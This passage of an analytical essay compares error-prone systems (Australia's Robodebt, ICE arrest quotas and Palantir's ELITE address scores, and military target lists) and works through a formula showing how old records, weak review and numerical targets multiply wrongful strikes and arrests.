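In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at the other department while they prepared the Cabinet submission. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The report found that four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Commission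 did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Thin review therefore only partly explains what happened, because reviewers had found the error and some officials kept that finding from people who could have stopped the scheme.

### A reported goal of 3,000 arrests a day

Evidence of a numerical goal is more disputed in the American case. Gibson and Kight (2025) reported in *Scoop* that Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had demanded more immigration arrests from ICE. Miller publicly said the goal was 3,000 arrests a day, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*.

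The government denied the arrest quota in a letter to a federal appeals court. Justice Department lawyer Yaakov Roth wrote that neither ICE's leaders nor its field offices had been "directed to meet any numerical quota or target", according to KTIK. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes a further denial, that "no such goal has been set as a matter of policy". Roth attributed the figure of 3,000 arrests a day to press reports quoting a White House adviser. Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025) described the letter as a retreat from a widely cited target.

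At a hearing in 2025, however, an ICE officer testified that his team had verbal instructions to aim for eight arrests a day, according to Techdirt. When the plaintiff's lawyer called this a quota, the government's lawyer objected, but the judge allowed the word. In October 2026, ICE's leaders told agents nationwide to aim for 3,000 arrests a day and 19,000 a week, according to two sources who spoke to CNN (Lopez, 2026, *ICE Instructed to Increase Daily Immigrant Arrests to 3,000, Reports CNN*). The weekly figure works out at 3,000 arrests on each weekday and 2,000 on each weekend day. That level of detail suggests the target was a working instruction rather than a slogan.

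The officer's testimony is good evidence of a quota for one team, though a local supervisor could have set it. The report of a national order relies on anonymous sources, and both orders were verbal, so there may be no document to settle the matter. Roth's letter could have been accurate when he wrote it and out of date a year later.

Actual arrests have stayed below 3,000 a day. The table uses Axios' *New data* (2025), a July report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* (2026). The sources may not count exactly the same arrests.

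| Period | Arrests per day | Share of 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025, ICE's main removal unit | about 1,100 | 37% |
| Year to September 2026, average | about 1,345 | 45% |
| Peak day reported in the summer of 2026 | more than 2,400 | 80% |

Millions of people live in the United States without legal permission, so a goal this high does not force ICE to arrest the wrong people. NATO's planners in 1999, by contrast, could not find 2,000 worthwhile targets in Serbia. ICE's difficulty is finding people quickly enough, which puts pressure on the work of locating and checking them. The ACLU of Southern California's *All that matters is numbers, pure numbers. Quantity over quality* quotes an ICE insider who described the effect in the words of its title. The group opposes the arrests, and one anonymous remark can't show how often officers cut corners, but Israeli officers who felt judged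 by the number of targets they produced described something similar.

The Department of Homeland Security presents the arrests as ordinary law enforcement. Its spokeswoman said anyone who enters the country illegally will be found, arrested and deported. Neither this defence nor the denial of a quota addresses how ICE makes sure it has the right person.

### Scores for addresses and records of citizenship

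ICE finds people with tools such as ELITE, which is made by Palantir, the main contractor for Maven. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’: The Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid* describes a map of people whom ICE might deport, with a file on each and a "confidence score" for their current address. The scores draw on data from the health department and other agencies, according to a manual published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Fortune (2026) reports that the data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Palantir and the government did not answer Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

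A score that shows doubt about an address is better than the Belgrade target folder, which presented a guess as a fact. But the score measures only whether a person lives at an address, not whether the government may deport that person. If the citizenship record is wrong, an accurate address will lead officers to a citizen's home.

Addresses can be wrong too. If a score of 80 means that the address is right four times in five, a team that visits ten such addresses can expect to find somebody else at about two of them. A team that needs eight arrests that day has a reason to question whoever opens the door. The ACLU reports that the app also appears to show other people near a chosen location, and that ICE uses it to find "target rich" areas.

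Older evidence indicates that the citizenship records contain errors. Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen, was in police custody in Los Angeles when ICE issued a detainer, a request that a jail hold someone for immigration officers. An ICE database had wrongly listed him as a non-citizen, according to Immigration Impact. *FRE 1006 Summary* (2020), which his lawyers compiled for the lawsuit that followed, gives other examples of citizens for whom ICE issued detainers after database checks alone. It draws on 59 exhibits from one federal court district in California. The lawyers selected these examples, so they show that the error recurred but do not give its rate.

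In 2019 a district court barred ICE from issuing detainers to people like Gonzalez on the basis of database searches alone. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Gonzalez v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020), partly because the lower court's findings on the databases' reliability were incomplete. The appeals court sent the question of reliability back for more evidence, as ILRC's *Explaining the Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2021) points out, and did not itself find the databases reliable. Their reliability matters because detainers led to an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of ICE arrests, according to ILRC's *Update in the Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2022).

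When an immigrant becomes a citizen, somebody has to update a record that was once correct, as with the truck workshop that became a clinic. All the cases in the lawyers' summary predate the reported goal of 3,000 arrests a day. They are good evidence of faulty records and of detainers issued without further checks, but not of how a quota affects errors.

### What an appeal can and cannot correct

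A wrong debt can be cancelled and the money returned, and a citizen whom ICE arrests by mistake can at least tell the officers so. The Ninth Circuit also required a prompt, neutral review, usually within 48 hours, of whether ICE had good grounds to hold someone on a detainer. Nobody told the school in Minab that it was on a target list, so it had no chance to object, and a later review could not undo the children's deaths.

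Reversible errors can still do permanent harm. Two mothers told the Australian commission about sons who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and the commission was confident there had been other such deaths. People who are refunded or released also cannot recover the years they spent dealing with debt collectors or the days they spent in a cell.

Appeals did little to slow Robodebt as a whole. When a recipient won at the tribunal, the department corrected that person's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after the March 2017 ruling. The Attorney-General's Department summary describes the scheme as a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

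The chance to object may have made the department's first check worse. Officials defended averaging by saying that recipients could correct the figures, but this left the checking to people who might never have received the letter. An air force cannot rely on such corrections, because it gets no reply from the people in a building before it bombs them. It has to find the mistake itself or hear of it from someone else, as US officials did when Médecins Sans Frontières gave them the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz.

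Courts can also restrain a civilian programme while it is running. In July 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred immigration agents in the Los Angeles area from using race, language or location to choose whom to stop. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September, but the people affected had been able to argue their case in court while the arrests continued.

Complaints from people wrongly billed or arrested also help officials find errors. Australia could eventually list the people it had billed by averaging their income, and repay them. The coalition that bombed Islamic State hardly ever interviewed survivors, and it still has no comparable list of its mistakes.

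The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the tribunal's first-level rulings on important points of law, and a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The pause during a dispute is the hardest of these measures to copy in war, because a commander can wait for an answer only before launching the missile.

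## How old records, thin review and numerical goals combine: a worked calculation

Before any missile leaves, a commander can reduce the number of wrongful strikes by using fresher records, checking them better or attacking fewer targets. A short formula shows how these choices affect each other:

expected wrongful strikes = N × s × (1 − c)

N is the number of targets staff propose, s is the share of those targets' records that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong records that review catches. "Expected" means the average over many repeats of the same campaign. No armed force appears to have published s or c for a real campaign, so the inputs below are invented except where a sentence names a source. The calculation can therefore show how the causes interact, but not how many mistakes any army made.

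### How fast records go wrong

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a country's military sites turn civilian each year. After one year 99.5 per cent of the records are still right, after two years 99.5 per cent of those, and after ten years about 95.1 per cent of the original number. The general formula is s = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of change (0.005 here), t is the age of the records in years and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. For 1,000 targets it gives:

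| Age of the records | Wrong records | Left if review catches 90% | Left if review catches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 25 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 years | 49 | 5 | 24 |
| 20 years | 95 | 9.5 | 48 |

If analysts re-examined every site once every three years, the average record would be 18 months old and seven or eight in 1,000 would be wrong. To match that error rate, a command with ten-year-old records would need a review that caught 85 per cent of the errors.

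The result depends heavily on λ. If people on a list change address at a rate of 20 per cent a year, a third of the addresses are wrong after two years. In a war zone the rate can be higher. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes American strikes in March 2017 on two supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria. The intelligence on each came from a single report that was months old. Commanders had found the targets earlier but, for military reasons, waited until allied troops were pushing into the town, which gave the buildings more time to change use. The strikes killed at least ten civilians.

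### What review time buys

Ten people working 12 hours can spend an average of 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Central Command's civilian-protection team had one person after the cuts, who could spend an average of 43 seconds on each target in the same time.

A larger N can increase wrongful strikes in two ways, by adding wrong records to the list and by leaving less time to check each target. Suppose the ten people catch 80 per cent of wrong records when they have 500 targets and 14.4 minutes for each, but only 60 per cent when they have 1,000 targets. With ten-year-old records, doubling the list then quadruples the expected number of wrongful strikes, from 5 to 20.

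That assumes extra minutes help a lot, and the evidence from other kinds of checking is mixed. Radiologists do a similar task when they look through many normal images for a few abnormal ones. *Computed tomographic colonography* reports that radiologists who spent 16 per cent longer on bowel scans they judged normal found about 1 per cent more growths. If that pattern held, doubling the time would raise the detection rate by only about 5 per cent. But these radiologists spent half an hour on an average normal scan, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when someone has 43 seconds.

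More time also does little good if the file contains nothing that would reveal the mistake. At the bombing sites Khan visited in Iraq and Syria, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. In January 2017, a planned strike on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in eastern Mosul hit three civilian homes and killed 16 people, while three Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched.

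The catch rate may also fall as the database improves. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people search images for a particular object. When the experimenters made the object rare, the share that people missed rose from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent, and earlier studies found a similar pattern in radiologists and airport screeners. Suppose a command cleans up its records so that 5 in 1,000 are wrong instead of 49, but its reviewers, who now hardly ever see a bad one, catch 65 per cent instead of 90. Expected wrongful strikes fall from 5 to just under 2, but they would have fallen to 0.5 with the old catch rate.

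Target reviewers may be less prone to this than airport screeners. In several of the experiments, people missed rare objects more often only if they were told after each image whether they had been right, and an analyst who approves a building seldom finds that out. Where the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce it in which neither forcing people to slow down nor having them search in pairs helped. The only method that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

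A command could try something similar by planting records it knew to be wrong. This might not make reviewers better, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. But counting how many planted records the reviewers caught would give the command an estimate of c, which is otherwise hard to measure.

### When a second check adds nothing

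If one review catches 90 per cent of wrong records and a second, independent review catches 90 per cent of the rest, together they catch 99 per cent. On average, about half a record would get through out of the 49 wrong ones in the ten-year-old database. If both reviewers rely on the same database and miss the same entries, the two reviews together catch only 90 per cent, and about five wrong records get through. The circular check before the Belgrade bombing was an extreme case of reviews sharing the same errors.

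Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose 8 of every 100 wrong records look correct in every source the reviewers share. The first reviewer misses those 8, and also misses 2 others through carelessness. The second reviewer will probably notice the 2, but not the 8. Two reviews therefore catch almost 92 per cent of the wrong records, and ten reviews would catch no more than 92 per cent. To find the other 8, the command needs somebody with a different source, such as a recent photograph or a colleague who has been to the town.

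Hospitals have measured how often people who are supposed to check each other's work do so independently. Many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines. In one study covered by *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nurses did the required double check more than 90 per cent of the time, so an audit of signatures would have found high compliance. But only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and those checks brought no significant benefit.

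A second reviewer can help a great deal under better conditions. In a British lung-screening trial, *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* found that radiologists detected 77.5 per cent of abnormalities alone and 90.8 per cent when they also had a trained radiographer's findings. An equally good and fully independent second reader would have raised the figure to about 95 per cent. False alarms also nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan, and one of the four radiologists, who was already catching 89 per cent, hardly improved. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found that second readings by specialists in the relevant field generally changed many reports. In targeting, the equivalent would be someone who knows the country's schools and clinics, rather than another officer with the same training as the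 first.

### The worst targets come last

Staff drawing up a list normally start with the targets they are surest of. Suppose that 95 per cent of the best 500 candidates are valid, but only 70 per cent of the next 500. A list of 500 then contains 25 errors before review, and a list of 1,000 contains 175, seven times as many.

On the longer list 17.5 per cent of the targets are wrong, but among the added targets the figure is 30 per cent. A commander deciding whether to extend the list should look at the second figure, because the average doesn't show how poor the additions are. The sample check on Lavender's output had the same weakness.

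Replacing rejected targets to meet a strict quota increases the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose review catches 90 per cent of the 175 errors. Without a quota, the force strikes the remaining 842 targets, about 18 of them wrongly. If it must strike 1,000, staff need about 158 replacements from a third group of candidates, only half of which are valid. They must review about 286 candidates to find enough that pass, and about 14 of the replacements will be errors that the review missed. Wrongful strikes rise from 18 to 32, even if the reviewers are as accurate as before and have time for the extra work.

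Social scientists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The number of targets that analysts find may be a fair guide to how well they understand an enemy's forces if nobody rewards them for finding more. Once somebody does, the easiest way to raise the number is to accept weaker candidates, so a longer list no longer shows that the analysts understand the enemy better.

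The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the related argument that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more that reliance corrupts the work the number was meant to measure. The formula captures less of this effect because it assumes that staff honestly propose the next-best target, whereas Phoenix offices could meet their quotas by counting people who had died in ordinary fighting. If staff start to redefine what counts as a valid target, even the first 500 targets get worse, and the records may not show it.

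### Why the causes multiply

The next table starts with a careful, modest campaign and changes one input at a time. For simplicity, it assumes that added targets are no worse than the rest.

| Campaign | Expected wrongful strikes |
| --- | --- |
| 500 targets, two-year-old records, review catches 90% | 0.5 |
| The same, with ten-year-old records | 2.4 |
| The same as the first, but review catches 50% | 2.5 |
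| The same as the first, but 1,000 targets | 1.0 |
| All three changes at once | 24.4 |

The three changes together produce 24 wrongful strikes, compared with about 5 if their effects added up, because each change multiplies errors that the others have already increased. The longer list contains more old records, and the weaker review lets through a larger share of them.

This also makes it hard to divide the blame. In the worst campaign, two-year-old records would have prevented about 80 per cent of the wrongful strikes, better review about 80 per cent, and a list half as long 50 per cent. These shares add up to 210 per cent because any one of the three remedies would have prevented many of the same strikes. So the officials who blame the old record for Minab and those who blame the officers who overrode the warnings can both be right.

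Which input matters most depends on the others. Raising the catch rate from 50 to 90 per cent prevents about 38 wrongful strikes among 1,000 targets with 20-year-old records, but only 2 if the records are a year old. For a person or a vehicle, λ is so high that a last look just before the strike probably prevents more errors than months of earlier research. The size of the list matters most once a force has used up its good candidates, as NATO did in Serbia. An air force facing an enemy with thousands of well-documented bases could add 500 targets and lose little accuracy.

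Research on industrial and medical accidents has long used the psychologist James Reason's comparison of an organisation's safeguards to slices of cheese with holes in different places. An accident happens only when the holes line up. Multiplying the miss rates of independent reviews expresses the same idea in arithmetic. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who was more pessimistic, argued that extra safeguards make a complicated system harder to understand, and that people have no time to recover from a mistake when each step follows quickly from the last.

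People also change how they work when they know someone else will check. Zhao and colleagues note that double-checking can blur responsibility, so that each nurse pays less attention. They also describe nurses who skipped the check when they thought the risk was low or trusted their colleagues, which they consider a possibly rational response to too little time. In the formula, adding a second review could therefore lower the catch rate of the first.

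The formula leaves out cases in which reviewers turn a correct record into a wrong one. Khan found several cases in which the military took a school, a bakery or a hospital off a no-strike list because it mistakenly believed that only the enemy was using the building. In one case, in Mosul in February 2017, analysts had seen children at the hospital in still images the week before. They decided that attacking at night would address the risk to the children, and the strike killed four civilians.

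### Cases that somebody chose because they failed

Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab are well documented because the strikes there went wrong. Such cases can show how an old record leads to a mistaken strike, but measuring how much an old record raises the risk would also require knowing how many old records led to accurate strikes.

Suppose investigators examine ten wrongful strikes and find that eight of the targets carried a warning that the intelligence was old. These ten cases alone can't show whether targets with a warning were more likely to be wrong, because that depends on what share of all targets carried one. If 40 per cent did, a target with a warning was six times as likely to be wrong as one without, but if 80 per cent did, both were equally likely to be wrong.

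The known cases are also a skewed sample of the failures. When a strike hits an embassy or a school by mistake, a government or parents can complain. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the army left years ago, nobody may ever report the error. A force could correct for both problems by re-examining a random sample of all the targets it struck, whether or not anyone complained.

### Published error rates

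Hamre gave Congress a breakdown of the 30 known incidents of unintended damage in NATO's war over Kosovo. In ten, the weapon damaged the intended target but also killed civilians. Mechanical faults caused two, and people identified the wrong target in four, including the embassy. The Pentagon had not yet explained the other 14. Depending on how many of those 14 were also wrong targets, the known total was between 4 and 18 out of about 900, or 0.4 to 2 per cent. Hamre's figure of 99.9 per cent success counted only mistakes in target development, before the aircraft took off.

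A success rate calculated over all targets can also make a weak review look good. A review that missed about half of the 49 wrong records in the ten-year-old database would still leave 976 of the 1,000 targets correctly classified. Similarly, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists misread 33 per cent of the films that showed an abnormality, but that the error rate in ordinary practice, where most films are normal, is about 4 per cent.

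The war against Islamic State produced more official figures, though they count cases of harm to civilians, not wrong targets. Central Command (CENTCOM) reported 145 credible cases up to May 2017, which it gave as 0.31 per cent of 46,534 "engagements". A strike can include several engagements, so the same cases are 0.66 per cent of the 21,910 strikes. By December 2017 the count was 220 cases in 28,783 strikes, or 0.76 per cent. CENTCOM explained in that later release that it often called a report "non-credible" only because evidence was lacking.

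Rates of civilian deaths per strike published during a campaign tend to be too low because many cases are still open. At the end of 2017 the coalition acknowledged 831 civilian deaths, or one for every 35 strikes, and still had 406 reports to assess. Less than two years later, CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2019) put the total at 1,347, or one for every 26 strikes.

The military listed misidentification as a cause in 4 per cent of the cases it accepted. That is about nine cases in nearly 29,000 strikes, which implies a wrongful targeting rate of 0.03 per cent. The ground survey by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal suggests a rate of about 10 per cent, some 300 times as high. They chose populated places, but that can't explain a gap this wide unless almost every error happened in a town.

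Their result does not depend much on which strikes they included. In a subset of 65 strikes, 15 killed civilians, according to the extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018). That is 23 per cent, close to the one in five they found overall.

Part of the gap comes from how the military classified its cases. In a dissenting footnote to the Pentagon's 2018 study, Larry Lewis and a colleague warned that a force with few troops on the ground would systematically undercount misidentifications. Even if misidentification had been a factor in 17 per cent of the accepted cases, as it was at the sites the New York Times visited, the official rate would be only 0.13 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore come from incidents the military never accepted.

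Even less data is available for Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) found no official totals in September. It quotes the Human Rights Activists News Agency, which had documented 1,701 civilian deaths by April, but that figure does not separate wrong targets from bystanders, or American strikes from Israeli ones. A single confirmed error among more than 1,000 targets on the first day isn't enough to establish the error rate either, because exactly one wrongful strike could occur by chance whether the expected number was 5 or 0.1.

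### The case for speed

The formula counts only wrongful strikes. A fast, heavy opening could save more civilians than careful checking if it ended the war sooner. *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1999, made the military argument for such an opening. NATO crews averaged only 48 strike sorties a day in the first week. According to the article, heavy surprise attacks on the full set of strategic targets would have had the best chance of shutting down the Yugoslav regime.

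Suppose that hurrying review cuts the share of errors it catches from 90 to 50 per cent, so that a list of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old records leads to 24 wrongful strikes instead of 5. If each kills eight people, the 19 extra strikes kill 152. If the war would otherwise kill 20 civilians a day, the fast opening must end it about eight days sooner to offset those deaths. Offsetting a single strike as deadly as the one on the school in Minab would require the same reduction.

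Hoping for eight days is not unreasonable, but planners have often been wrong about how long a war will last. They expected the war in Kosovo to take two or three days, and it lasted 78. Almost seven months after the heavy first day in Iran, Responsible Statecraft still described that war as unfinished. Nobody can know whether a slower start would have made it longer.

A commander can also start the attack quickly with a shorter list. If the oldest 200 of the 1,000 records contain half of the errors, leaving those targets out of the first attack halves the expected number of wrongful strikes and still leaves 800 targets. Anyone arguing for speed then has to show that striking the oldest 200 on the first day, instead of after a check, would end the war sooner.
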